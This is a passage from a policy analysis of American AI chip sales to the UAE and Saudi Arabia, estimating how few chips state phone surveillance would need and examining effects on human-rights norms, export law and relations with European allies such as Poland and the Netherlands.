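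Saudi Arabia has 36.4 million people. On the same assumptions, it would need about 5,500 chips at the speed of the Gulf Arabic system. That is 16% of the 35,000 chips approved for Humain. At the fastest Qwen speed, it would need about 380.

The estimate also assumes that the state can record the calls. The Emirati government controls both national phone companies, and Freedom House reports that one of them, Etisalat, must store call logs and give the regulator access to data. These logs show only who called whom, so the state would also need to record the audio of every call. It could not listen to encrypted calls unless it hacked the phone. As of 2022, however, the UAE restricted free calls on apps such as WhatsApp, which pushed people towards networks that the state controls.

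The transcripts would contain many errors. In *How Far Can the Gemma 4 Speech Encoder Go*, Abdelkhalik (2026) tested the Gulf Arabic system on a public recording of a Saudi customer-service call, and it got about one word in five wrong. He cites error rates near 50% on a benchmark of Arabic phone conversations, even for large commercial systems. A search of such text would miss some critics and flag many people who had said nothing critical. Wrongly flagging 1% of residents would produce 110,000 suspects. But officers could still listen to the flagged recordings. A government whose courts jail people on vague charges also has less reason than most to worry about false alarms.

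A government could monitor every phone call with a small part of the approved supply, so keeping most of the chips in commercial use would not rule this out. Refusing large shipments would not prevent it either, because 35,000 chips would serve this purpose almost as well as 500,000. Even the Diffusion Rule's basic ceiling for the UAE was far higher than the task requires, and Abdelkhalik ran a simpler version of his system on ordinary computer processors.

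### Agents that profile everyone

Transcription produces a lot of text, but a government would gain more from software that could read it, connect it to other records and judge who is a threat. A rough calculation shows when the size of a shipment would start to matter.

At 150 words a minute, the UAE's calls would come to about 50 billion words a day, or 75 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process). A model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. If it uses 100 billion parameters at a time and each chip sustains a quadrillion operations a second, well below a GB300's peak, about 170 chips could process every transcript once. Analyzing the transcripts may therefore take fewer chips than producing them.

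An AI agent needs far more computing power because it works through a task in many steps and may reread a person's messages, contacts, travel and payments at each one. If an agent processed a million tokens a day for each of 11 million residents, the same assumptions would give about 25,500 chips, or nearly three-quarters of G42's 35,000. Watching only 100,000 people this closely would take about 230 chips.

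These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, since writing text takes more chip time than reading it and smaller models would need less. But the gap between the two uses is large enough that an error of that size would not close it. A government needs very few chips to closely watch the people it already suspects. Large shipments matter when it tries to find critics it does not yet suspect, by giving every resident the scrutiny that a security service once reserved for a few. A cap on quantity would make that harder, at least until the models needed fewer chips to run.

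### Whether more surveillance means more control

Cheap monitoring helps a government only if it changes what people do, and the best evidence on this comes from China and predates capable language models. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao, Yang and colleagues, 2023) matched records of local unrest with government purchases of facial-recognition software. Local governments in places with more unrest later bought more of the software.

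The economists used the weather to test whether the software then reduced protest, because people are more likely to protest in good weather, which has nothing to do with police budgets. The same good weather led to less unrest in places that had already bought more of the technology. The firms that won the contracts later developed more products, including commercial ones.

In *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), Xu Xu compared Chinese counties before and after they introduced digital surveillance systems. Local governments that adopted them spent more on public security and arrested more political activists, but provided fewer public goods. Xu argues that a ruler who cannot tell opponents from supporters has to keep everyone fairly content, but may arrest the opponents instead once surveillance identifies them.

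Both studies support the view that better information makes repression more effective, but their findings may not fully apply to the Gulf. They concern cameras and police databases in a country with frequent local protests, while the UAE has few protests left to suppress. Oil revenue also funds generous public benefits for Emirati citizens, so the trade-off that Xu describes may be weaker there. In the Gulf, the chips are more likely to affect private speech. Human Rights Watch already describes widespread self-censorship in the UAE, and people who believe that every call is machine-transcribed may say less on the phone even if the transcripts are inaccurate.

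In a second paper, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), Beraja and colleagues studied international sales of facial-recognition technology. They found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy it from China, especially in years of unrest, but found no such pattern in AI purchases from the United States. Defenders of the Gulf deals could fairly cite this result, although it concerns finished products. The buyer of an AI chip decides what software to run on it, and can choose Chinese software such as the Qwen models.

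### Military uses

The argument's first premise covers war as well as repression, and for war the UAE's record abroad matters more than its record at home. Human Rights Watch describes growing evidence that the UAE has supported the Rapid Support Forces, an armed group that has committed widespread war crimes in Sudan's civil war. With the broadcaster France 24, it found that the group had used munitions the Emirati military had acquired earlier. Reuters and the New York Times reported that the UAE sent the group weapons through an airbase in eastern Chad. The UAE denies arming the group.

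If the reports are right, the UAE has already passed military goods to a force that commits atrocities. Armed forces can use AI chips to search drone and satellite images, translate intercepted messages and train software that recognises targets. The UAE could send an ally the results, such as a list of coordinates, without moving the chips from Abu Dhabi, so this help would be harder to trace than ammunition.

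It is less clear how much a large stock of chips would add in war than in phone surveillance. Training a model to recognise vehicles in drone footage takes little computing power by current standards, and the finished model can run on a small processor in the drone itself. Analysing images and messages from across a whole war would take more computing power.

### Who would control the chips

The risk therefore depends more on who can decide what runs on the chips than on how many are in the country. Under the July 2026 rule, the Emirati armed forces and other government agencies can buy their own chips without a licence and use them without going through a company. A few thousand chips would be enough for them to transcribe every phone call and closely watch the people they already suspect, but not to profile every resident with AI agents.

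G42 is formally a company, but its chairman is the national security adviser, so it would be very unlikely to refuse a request from the security services. Emirati law would do little to prevent such cooperation, because the data-protection law that took effect in 2022 does not apply to government data, according to Freedom House. Toukan (2025), in *The Gulf's AI Rise and the Risk of Entrenching Authoritarianism*, notes that Gulf governments regulate AI mainly through non-binding strategies and guidelines. She adds that the American deals include only commercial-grade security safeguards.

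A month before the sales were announced, Adamson (2025) observed in *The UAE's Trump-Era AI Strategy* that the UAE worked hard to calm American fears about China but did little about concerns over surveillance. One would expect this if the UAE was responding to what the United States asked for.

In Saudi Arabia, Humain plans to offer its own language model as well as computing power. The Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *In the “AI race” human rights should not be left behind* (2025) warns that such a model could shape what people learn about current events and generate smear campaigns against activists. The group gives no example of Humain's model being used this way. But Saudi Arabia jails people for what they post online, and a state-owned company's chatbot is unlikely to answer questions about the royal family candidly.

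By contrast, an American company that runs a data centre for customers abroad knows who holds each account, sets the terms of use and can cut a customer off. But it may not know what the customer is doing. In August 2025 the Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. Only after this report did Microsoft act. It investigated, found evidence for parts of the report and withdrew some services from the unit the next month.

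Defenders of the sales, including Sacks, reply that most of the capacity will be commercial. OpenAI, which is due to use the first part of the Abu Dhabi campus, has customers across the world. If these plans hold, most of the chips will be used to write code and answer questions for people outside the UAE.

This argument is a good answer to the fear that a 5 GW campus would be built for spying, but it doesn't address the narrower worry that a small share of the chips would be enough. Monitoring every phone call in the UAE would take at most a few thousand chips, and even G42's minority share under the draft agreement would have been 100,000 a year. A stronger defense of the sales is that a government that needs so few chips could probably get them anyway, so refusing to sell would have protected very few people.

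That reply is weakest for population-wide profiling by AI agents, which would take tens of thousands of chips under Emirati control. It also doesn't justify supplying the security services directly. Langlois's *As Trump Embraces AI in the UAE, Human Rights Fall* suggests limiting cooperation to low-risk fields such as health care and urban planning. But a chip bought for a hospital can transcribe phone calls at night, so this limit would work only if somebody outside the Emirati government could see what the chips were running.

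## Which norms on AI exist and how a sale could weaken them

The second and third premises of the argument against the sales are that norms against repressive uses of AI exist and that the sales weaken them. Whether they are true depends on how norms gain and lose force.

### How norms spread and decay

Scholars of international relations define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, such as states. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, add that a norm carries a sense of "ought", so there is evidence of a norm when other states disapprove of a breach and the offender gives reasons for it. For example, the United States felt compelled to explain why it insisted on keeping land mines in South Korea because a norm against mines was emerging.

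Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a norm into three stages. First, campaigners persuade a few governments. Then, once enough have joined, others follow quickly because they want to look legitimate. Finally, the norm becomes so familiar that nobody debates it. Campaigners for women's suffrage needed more than 80 years, from 1848 to 1930, to win over 20 states, but another 48 followed in the next 20 years. This tipping point rarely comes before a third of states have adopted a norm, which today would mean about 65.

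Finnemore and Sikkink call a state "critical" to a norm if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without that state. A ban on land mines, for example, needs the countries that make them. The United States meets this test for any norm about who may buy AI chips, because American companies design most of them. It is less clearly critical to a norm about how governments use AI on their own citizens. Norms can also spread without US support. More than 120 states signed the land-mine treaty in December 1997, although the United States had refused.

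Not every dispute weakens a norm. In *Things We Lost in the Fire*, Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013) distinguish arguments about a norm's application (does it cover this case?) from arguments about its validity (should anyone have to obey it?). Arguments about application are routine and can make a norm clearer. They mostly had this effect on the "responsibility to protect", the principle that other states should act when a government fails to shield its people from atrocities. The dispute over commercial whaling moved from application to validity, and the ban weakened. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann consider a norm to be eroding when breaches become widespread and governments stop calling them breaches.

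In *International Norm Disputes*, Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern in six cases, from privateering to the torture ban. In the four modern cases, whether disputes moved towards the norm's validity depended on how fair the challengers thought international institutions were. This gives some support to Feakin's worry about double standards, although he was writing about one country's export policy rather than an international institution.

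A government can also break a norm while still praising it. In *Legitimacy, Hypocrisy, and the Social Structure of Unipolarity*, Finnemore (2008) argues that unrestrained hypocrisy undermines a dominant power's legitimacy, but that judicious hypocrisy can help it reconcile its ideals with its interests. She and Henry Farrell later called hypocrisy "central to Washington's soft power" in an essay excerpted in Crooked Timber's *Hypocrisy (Is The Greatest Luxury)* (2013). If they are right, selling chips with unenforced human-rights conditions might harm norms less than selling them with no conditions, because the US would at least acknowledge that the buyer's conduct matters.

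### The norms at stake

Seven sets of commitments bear on the Gulf sales. Only the Council of Europe convention is a treaty, and the rest are voluntary.

| Commitment | What it asks | United States | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI principles (2019) | Respect human rights, democratic values and privacy | Joined | Had not joined by December 2023; later status unconfirmed | Joined June 2025 |
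| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics (2021) | Among much else, no use of AI for mass surveillance | Outside UNESCO in 2021; rejoined 2023; due to leave on 31 December 2026 | Adopted | Adopted |
| Council of Europe convention on AI (2024) | Keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Signed, not ratified | No | No |
| G7 Hiroshima code of conduct (2023) | Companies should test advanced AI for risks and report them | Endorsed as a G7 member | Outside the G7, but in the process's Friends Group | Outside the G7 |
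| Political declaration on military AI (2023) | Use military AI lawfully and under responsible human command | Launched it | Had not endorsed it by late 2024 | Had not endorsed it by late 2024 |
| Texts of the military-AI summits (2023, 2024, 2026) | Similar principles, in more detail | Endorsed the first two, declined the third | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Code of the Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative (2023) | Weigh human rights before exporting technology that buyers could misuse | Co-founder | No | No |

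Under the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), everyone who deploys or operates AI should respect human rights and guard against "intentional misuse". The Saudi Gazette reported that Saudi Arabia signed up to it in June 2025, a month after the chip deals. The OECD (2026) reports that the UAE takes part in nine of its bodies and adheres to four of its legal instruments. But a document on the Austrian Federal Chancellery's website lists the eight non-members that had accepted the AI principles by December 2023, and the UAE is not among them.

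UNESCO's recommendation is the most relevant to monitoring phone calls. Tolley (2021) reported in *Artificial Intelligence* that all 193 members at the time, including the UAE, adopted it in November 2021. Both Gulf governments have therefore accepted in writing that states should not use AI for mass surveillance. This norm passed the tipping point on the day it appeared, if measured by the number of states that accepted it. But governments adopted the text together, with no inspections or penalties, so agreeing required almost nothing of them.

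Gulf states were more careful about the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which could bind them. The Council invited them to help negotiate it, but none took part, according to Computer Weekly's *Autocratic UAE gets democratic artificial intelligence*. Neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia has ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main treaty that protects privacy and free expression.

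Most of these commitments concern how states and companies build or use AI. Only the code of the Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative is written mainly for governments that control exports. The United States launched the initiative with Australia, Denmark and Norway in December 2021, and about 25 states had endorsed the code by the spring of 2023. Nearly all states support the norm against using AI for mass surveillance, at least on paper, but only a small group, led by the United States, had backed the norm against selling the means to do it. The Gulf sales bear most directly on this second norm.

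### Human rights in American export law

The United States also wrote a version of the sellers' norm into its own law. The Export Control Reform Act lists protecting human rights and promoting democracy among the foreign-policy purposes of export controls. The oldest instrument is the "crime control" category, which covers police and security equipment such as fingerprint analysers and devices that identify people by their voices. When reviewing applications to export this equipment, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) must consider whether the buyer might use it to abuse human rights. A separate statute restricts these licences for governments with a consistent pattern of gross human-rights violations. In October 2020, during Trump's first term, BIS extended the human-rights review to nearly all other controlled goods, so the review also applied to AI chips when BIS began controlling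 them two years later.

Officials carry out this review only when an exporter applies for a licence. Under the July 2026 rule, exporters don't need one to supply Emirati government agencies with AI chips, or with crime-control items that licence exception STA covers.

BIS does not mention human rights in the rule it published in the Federal Register. It says it will judge companies seeking STA access by American national-security and foreign-policy interests, including the companies' "compliance capabilities and track record". Foreign-policy interests can include human rights under the Export Control Reform Act, but BIS does not say it will interpret them that way.

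The exception has limits. STA's general terms exclude instruments of torture, restraints such as leg irons, and devices for covert listening, so Emirati police still need a licence for those. The terms do not appear to exclude equipment that identifies a speaker by voice. BIS also kept its power to restrict particular buyers, and since 2023 its regulations have listed human-rights abuse as a reason for blacklisting a company.

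By the land-mine test, the missing explanation suggests that BIS felt little pressure to justify itself on human rights, though it explained at length why it trusted the UAE with weapons-related technology. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the rule moved the UAE between country groups that mainly concern weapons proliferation, and officials writing such rules may discuss little else out of habit. Human rights were also not the reason for the UAE's earlier licence requirement.

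### What happened when Washington broke a stronger norm

The sales are too recent to show how other governments will respond, but researchers have studied an earlier American challenge to a norm. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Bush administration tortured terrorism suspects and reinterpreted the law to permit it. In *Breaking the Ban?*, Schmidt and Sikkink (2019) examined whether this weakened the ban on torture elsewhere.

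They found little sign of a global decline. States kept ratifying the treaties against torture, and none withdrew. After 2000, 26 countries formally objected to reservations that seemed to undermine the main treaty, including reservations by the UAE and Qatar. Such objections had been rare before. Leaked American diplomatic cables showed European officials objecting to Washington's policy in private. In a dataset of 202 countries, the average torture score worsened during the 1980s but stayed roughly flat from 2000 to 2011.

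By contrast, 40 governments had helped Washington by seizing suspects, hosting secret prisons or torturing prisoners. Their average torture scores did not differ significantly from those of other countries before 2001, but worsened relative to them afterwards. Saudi Arabia and the UAE contributed to a sharp worsening in 2006–07. Scores did not worsen in the democracies that had helped, which Schmidt and Sikkink attribute partly to officials' fear of prosecution.

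The study cannot prove that helping Washington caused the extra abuse, since governments that joined the programme may also have faced growing security threats at home. Schmidt and Sikkink also checked whether publicity about the programme had led monitors to report more abuse. They found this unlikely because the European governments that investigators had exposed accounted for almost none of the rise.

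If the chip sales work in the same way, the buyers' behavior will worsen first, and what the rest of the world considers acceptable may never change. The comparison with torture is imperfect. The AI commitments should be easier to weaken because they are new, vague and mostly voluntary, while the torture ban is old, precise and legally absolute. But Washington asked its partners to take part in torture, and it is not asking Abu Dhabi to spy on anyone.

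### How the sales could erode a norm

**Precedent.** Other governments have quoted American policy on torture. A European official said in 2004 that Sudan had borrowed the American concept of "illegal combatants" to justify some of its actions, and the government of Comoros later described its own treatment of detainees as "enhanced interrogation techniques". A government that wanted to sell surveillance technology to a repressive customer could cite the US chip sales to Abu Dhabi in the same way, though no government is known to have done so. The precedent is clearer within American policy, where lawyers already expect the UAE rule to serve as a template for other partners.

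The evidence for silence about breaches is stronger. In Riyadh in May 2025, at the start of the tour that produced the chip deals, Trump criticised "Western interventionists" for giving the region "lectures on how to live". He was questioning whether outsiders should judge Gulf governments at all. In Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's terms, this goes beyond disputing how a norm applies to a particular case, such as whether an arrest was lawful.

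On 18 November 2025 Trump hosted the Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, at the White House. A reporter asked about Jamal Khashoggi, the journalist Saudi agents murdered in 2018. American intelligence agencies had concluded that the crown prince approved the operation to capture or kill him. Trump replied that "things happen", said the crown prince had known nothing about it, and praised the prince's record on human rights. The Commerce Department approved chip sales to Humain the next day.

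If a norm were losing force, we would expect breaches to be excused in this way. But the visit also covered fighter jets, a defence agreement and Saudi investment, so nobody can say how much of the leniency was due to chips. Two months later, the English High Court ordered Saudi Arabia to compensate a dissident for hacking his phones. The norm still held where a court could enforce it, as one would expect from Schmidt and Sikkink's findings.

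Access to American technology used to depend less on shared values than Feakin implies in his RUSI essay, which complains that it no longer does. The Biden administration's Diffusion Rule favoured close allies and secure supply chains, and the administration's main demand of G42 was that it cut its ties to Chinese technology. Treatment of dissidents was a factor for officials to consider when they reviewed a licence, but never a published condition of access. The new element in 2025 was money, as the first licences followed a matching Emirati investment in the United States.

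Other democracies have also been flexible about which countries they admit to groups that promote AI norms. The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, hosted by the OECD, is a group of governments that promotes responsible AI. Applicants must show a "proactive role in advancing responsible AI grounded in human rights", and existing members decide by consensus, according to Middle East AI News' *Saudi Arabia becomes member of OECD-hosted GPAI*. The partnership had 44 members, including all the OECD countries, when Saudi Arabia and Malta joined in February 2026, according to the OECD. Saudi Arabia had executed a record number of people the year before. Members may have hoped to influence the kingdom from within. Most of them had no chips to sell, so the American deals alone cannot explain why the human-rights criterion was so easy to meet.

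A country that buys a lot of computing power may gain more say in the rules on AI. In January 2026 the UAE joined Pax Silica, the American-led group on AI supply chains. The group aims to set "standards and guardrails" for the semiconductor sector (Ghaith, 2026, *UAE formally joins Pax Silica tech alliance in boost to AI sector*). The UAE's ambassador, Al Otaiba, welcomed the prospect of AI "guided by shared standards". The Emirati delegation to the group's second summit in Washington included G42, Core42 and the investment company MGX (Dubai Eye, *UAE joins global AI initiative at Washington summit*).

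The UAE already had a say in international AI policy before it received the chips. The UAE Government's *UAE's International Stance on Artificial Intelligence Policy* cites the country's role in the United Nations' advisory body on AI and its leadership of Security Council meetings on AI and disinformation. Pax Silica, the forum most closely linked to the chip deals, focuses mainly on secure supply, and there is no sign yet that the UAE has used it to weaken a rule on surveillance.

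Influence through practice is harder to observe. Pablo Chavez, who wrote the CSET brief on the Gulf deals, calls it "norm divergence". Once a government runs its own data centres and trains its own models, its habits on data use, transparency and military applications can become local standards, even if no technology leaks to China. Those habits can also spread abroad, because a company that builds other governments' systems can introduce its own standards without taking part in negotiations. Computer Weekly reports that G42 has announced deals to help Thailand, Kazakhstan, Turkey and Malaysia develop what it calls "responsible AI".

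### Whether Washington's own withdrawal matters more

Defenders of the sales can object that such new, non-binding commitments have little force to lose. They are largely right about the norm on using AI. Gulf governments adopted UNESCO's text and kept monitoring and jailing their critics, so the sales can hardly have removed a real restraint. Privacy and free expression are much older principles, set out in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, but they did not restrain these two governments either.

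The norm on selling is more at risk because it is new. The export code was about two years old when Trump announced the Gulf deals, and it had far too few followers to spread by imitation. Many norms fail at this stage. If the country that designs most AI chips ignores the code, other exporters have little reason to accept its limits.

A more damaging objection is that Washington has openly abandoned many of these norms, and began doing so before it sold the Gulf any chips. In February 2025, three months before Trump's tour, the United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. About 60 other governments and organisations signed it, including China and the UAE. In July 2025 the administration announced it would leave UNESCO. In September Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a United Nations meeting that the United States rejected any attempt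 by international bodies to take central control of AI. In February 2026 the United States and China both declined to endorse the text of the third military-AI summit, in Spain. Only 35 of the 85 countries present supported it.

That same month the UN General Assembly appointed a 40-member scientific panel on AI over American opposition. One seat went to an academic in Abu Dhabi, and the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs welcomed the decision in *UN General Assembly Appoints Dr. Tuka Alhanai to Independent International Scientific Panel* (2026).

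These refusals probably did more harm to the norms than the sales did. A chip sale is at most a failure to apply a rule. Officials who deny that international bodies should make rules for AI at all are disputing the validity of such rules, which is the kind of challenge that Zimmermann and colleagues associate with decline. Washington still supports some joint declarations, such as the Pax Silica summit's Joint Statement on AI Opportunities, which the UAE and 35 other countries signed. But it is promoting different expectations, centred on growth and trusted suppliers.

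A norm can survive an American refusal to accept it, as the land-mine treaty showed. *Contestation from Within* (2024) compared the American challenge to the torture ban with African governments' challenge to the duty to prosecute suspects at the International Criminal Court. The African challenge became more radical and spread to other governments, while the American one did not. But courts and treaties backed the torture ban, and the AI commitments mostly lack that support.

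The refusals and the sales may also reinforce each other. When Washington refuses to sign a declaration, other governments can infer that it will not defend the norm, and when it sells chips without human-rights conditions, they see that a buyer need not face any penalty for ignoring it. The two effects are hard to separate, but the refusals also make the sales harder to criticize. If Washington had signed every declaration and sold the chips on the same terms, critics could have accused it of hypocrisy and held it to its commitments, but now they have fewer commitments to cite.

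### The claim that American infrastructure carries democratic values

OpenAI argues nearly the opposite of Feakin. It presented Stargate UAE as the start of a global network of "democratic AI", which would spread free expression and free markets before China could spread an authoritarian alternative. On this view, the sales strengthen norms because the models running on the chips will reflect their developers' values.

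The claim has some merit. A chatbot that answers political questions frankly would give Emiratis information that their newspapers do not print. Valentin Weber of the German Council on Foreign Relations, who studies China's technology exports, told Computer Weekly that American involvement would reduce the use of Chinese technology in the UAE. He added that Chinese AI already installed in public surveillance systems would remain for some time.

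However, this argument concerns AI models, while US export rules cover chips, and the buyer of a chip chooses what software to run on it. Jan Völkel of the University of Ottawa, who monitors political change in the region, expected the UAE to use modern technology "to control and suppress citizens", regardless of who supplied it.

An American model's answers might be restricted too. The head of a political consultancy, who asked not to be named, predicted to Computer Weekly that OpenAI would fine-tune its product to suit the local government and that existing limits on speech would apply to it. The source was sympathetic to the UAE and did not report that OpenAI had agreed to anything. OpenAI declined to comment. Outsiders could easily test the prediction by asking the same questions in Abu Dhabi and London, for example about the imprisoned blogger Ahmed Mansoor, and comparing the answers.

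In a more careful version of the argument, Chavez claims only that Washington could build transparency and accountability into the projects, not that American technology is democratic in itself. He also recommends that Washington base access partly on intended use, separating civilian work from uses such as mass surveillance.

His own account of the deals shows how far they are from that. The best-governed is Microsoft's 2024 partnership with G42, which has a binding agreement between the companies, a joint compliance committee that is meant to meet quarterly, financial penalties, and arbitration in London. The companies have not published the agreement. The publicly known safeguards deal with export law, security and keeping out Chinese customers, and they appear to cover only the systems that Microsoft itself operates. When Chavez wrote in October 2025, there was no equivalent agreement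 for Stargate UAE or for the data centres with Nvidia chips that Humain, a Saudi company, will own, operate and use to train national models.

So far, American-run infrastructure has brought American security rules to the Gulf more reliably than it has brought democratic values. The Microsoft agreement's committee, penalties and arbitrators could enforce a clause against mass surveillance, but only if Microsoft could see enough of its customers' work to detect violations.

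Chavez also warns that American companies dependent on Gulf money and customers might take positions on human rights that they would otherwise have avoided.

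## How the sales affect established allies

The fourth premise is that established allies see a double standard in the Gulf sales and cooperate less with Washington as a result. An unhappy ally can complain, cooperate less on export controls by refusing new restrictions or enforcing old ones loosely, hedge by finding other suppliers or building its own capacity, or break with Washington by leaving a joint arrangement. Some of these responses harm the United States far more than others. Since January 2025, European allies have complained loudly and taken steps to hedge, but their quarrels with Washington have been about their own access to technology and their own companies' sales.

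### The dispute over the Diffusion Rule

Some of the angriest complaints were about restrictions on chip exports. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, published on 13 January 2025, put only 10 of the EU's 27 members in the top tier of countries that could buy chips freely. Greece, Portugal, Luxembourg and every country that had joined the EU since 2004 were in the tier below, according to the Polish Institute of International Affairs' analysis *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits*.

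Poland objected within two days. Its digital minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, called the rule "a bad signal for Poland" and said Washington had not informed his government in advance. He asked the foreign minister to take urgent measures and promised to raise the matter with Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner for technology, according to PAP's *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions*. One of his deputies, Dariusz Standerski, told a parliamentary committee the decision was "incomprehensible" and could harm economic relations, Polskie Radio reported. The founder of a Polish AI company said it "may be the greatest allied betrayal since World War II", according to Small Wars Journal.

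EU leaders worried that the US AI diffusion rule would divide the single market. If a German company could buy chips freely and a Polish one could not, neither the chips nor the AI services that ran on them could move freely between the two countries. In April 2026, almost a year after Trump announced the Gulf deals, Calcara and Meyers judged in *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* that the rule was probably the lowest point in transatlantic relations on AI.

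The Trump administration dropped the AI diffusion rule in May 2025, the same week it announced the Abu Dhabi campus. Since then, Polish companies have not needed a licence to buy advanced AI chips, while most buyers in the UAE still do. Allies therefore still get chips on better terms than the UAE, which counts against Feakin's prediction that they would resent a double standard.

In November 2025, Trump said that Nvidia's most advanced chips, the Blackwell generation, would go only to American companies. Later that month, the Commerce Department approved Blackwell chips for G42 and Humain. BIS's published enforcement practice contains no restriction that would keep these chips from allied buyers. If Washington had withheld them from Europe while approving them for G42 and Humain, allies would have had a clear case of unequal treatment.

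### The MATCH Act

The United States has mainly demanded that its allies restrict exports of the machines that make chips. The most important supplier is the Dutch company ASML, whose lithography machines print circuits onto silicon. Its most advanced models use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and ASML has never shipped one to China. The Dutch government withdrew the export licence for them in 2019, after American pressure, and restricted exports of some older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines in 2023.

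Many in Congress think these limits are too loose. FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group, argues that Chinese chipmakers have imported hundreds of older DUV machines and use them to make advanced chips by multi-patterning, which builds fine circuits through repeated exposures. American toolmakers face tighter limits and lose sales to Dutch and Japanese competitors.

In April 2026, Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. The bill is meant to stop adversaries from buying chipmaking equipment that they cannot build themselves, according to *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2026). It would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing such equipment in China. If they did not, the Commerce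 Department would have to apply American controls to their companies' machines.

The deadline differs between versions of the bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), which the bill's House sponsor offered in April, allows 240 days, with a single extension of up to 60. It sets out the following steps:

1. Within 90 days, US agencies identify the equipment and the Chinese factories that warrant controls.
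2. In the meantime, they negotiate with the allied governments.
3. By day 240, they either certify to Congress that every allied supplier has adopted equivalent controls or name those that have not.
4. The Commerce Secretary extends American controls to equipment from the countries on that list.

The act covers foreign products with any amount of controlled American content. ASML's machines would almost certainly be covered, because its subsidiary in San Diego develops and builds their light source. The US agencies may lift the controls once an ally adopts its own, and the act would expire after five years.

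Another clause bars the Commerce Secretary from using the 60-day extension in a way that harms American companies' technological lead over allied ones. This could reinforce European suspicions about US export controls. According to Calcara and Meyers, some European policymakers suspected that earlier controls were meant to favour American toolmakers, because Washington regularly granted some of those companies export licences while the Dutch government restricted ASML.

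Dutch objections have sharpened as a vote has approached. In June, NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026) reported that the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, had come out of talks in Washington mainly irritated. In November the foreign ministry said that extraterritorial measures "are unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). In early December the Dutch parliament warned Congress that the United States risked undermining its own technological advantage (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten then announced a direct appeal to Congress (The Hague Insider, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML*, 2026).

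Jetten called the bill "extremely ill-advised" and unnecessary, given the rules and agreements already in place, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026). Morningstar, a research firm cited in the same report, estimates that the bill threatens €5 billion to €7 billion of ASML's sales in China, or 15% to 21% of the company's total sales in 2025. But it says ASML could replace most of those sales by selling to other buyers, so the money explains only part of the Dutch reaction. Jetten also objected on grounds of sovereignty, arguing that Europeans must be able to decide their own economic future.

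The bill's supporters attached it to the annual defence bill, which Congress hopes to pass before the end of the year. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, said the attached bill was too broad and might have to wait until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026).

So far the Netherlands has complained and resisted a new restriction, but it has not loosened its existing controls, and Jetten relies on them in his argument. The dispute also began before the Gulf deals. In 2024 the Biden administration reportedly considered applying American export law to Dutch machines unless the Dutch government tightened its own rules.

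*New Momentum, Old Problems*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives several reasons why the Netherlands and Japan are reluctant to adopt new export controls, and none involves the Gulf. Both governments fear Chinese retaliation and would have to go through a slow legislative process. CSIS also argues that neither country can impose controls beyond those agreed under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on exports with military uses. That overstates the obstacle, since Calcara and Meyers list the Netherlands among several EU countries with their own national control lists.

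The United States has caused some of the decline in cooperation. According to CSIS, BIS has lost many of the experts who negotiated earlier agreements, restricted travel to Wassenaar meetings and sharply reduced its staff's contact with foreign governments. An ally that wanted to coordinate its controls with Washington would have fewer people to negotiate with.

### Access to American AI models

In June 2026 the US government also restricted foreigners' use of AI models. On 12 June Anthropic announced that it had shut off its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after receiving a government directive (Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). The directive barred access by any foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", and a US official confirmed that it came from the Commerce Department,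 according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic cut off all its customers, including Americans, to be sure of complying.

The department lifted the restrictions 18 days later, on 30 June, but kept the power to withdraw access again. Fable became available again, and Anthropic resumed expanding Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Mythos. The European Commission was still negotiating to join. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*, published that week, described the administration as "blocking allies" from the most powerful models. This was accurate for most of June, but the formal ban had ended by the time it was published.

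The order alarmed Europeans because it showed how quickly Washington could cut them off. But it did not favour the Gulf, because it applied equally to Emiratis and Germans. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, told Axios that trusted partners should take part in such decisions, "rather than having something that gets imposed". The Dutch government makes much the same complaint about the MATCH Act.

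The EU and several European governments joined the American-led Pax Silica group in late June, while the ban was still in force, so the ban did not cause a break with Washington. Two months earlier, Calcara and Meyers had described the EU as outside the group and the Netherlands as hesitant to join a project that bypassed the EU. The EU therefore moved closer to Washington on this issue after the first Gulf licences and after the UAE had joined the group.

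### Chips for China

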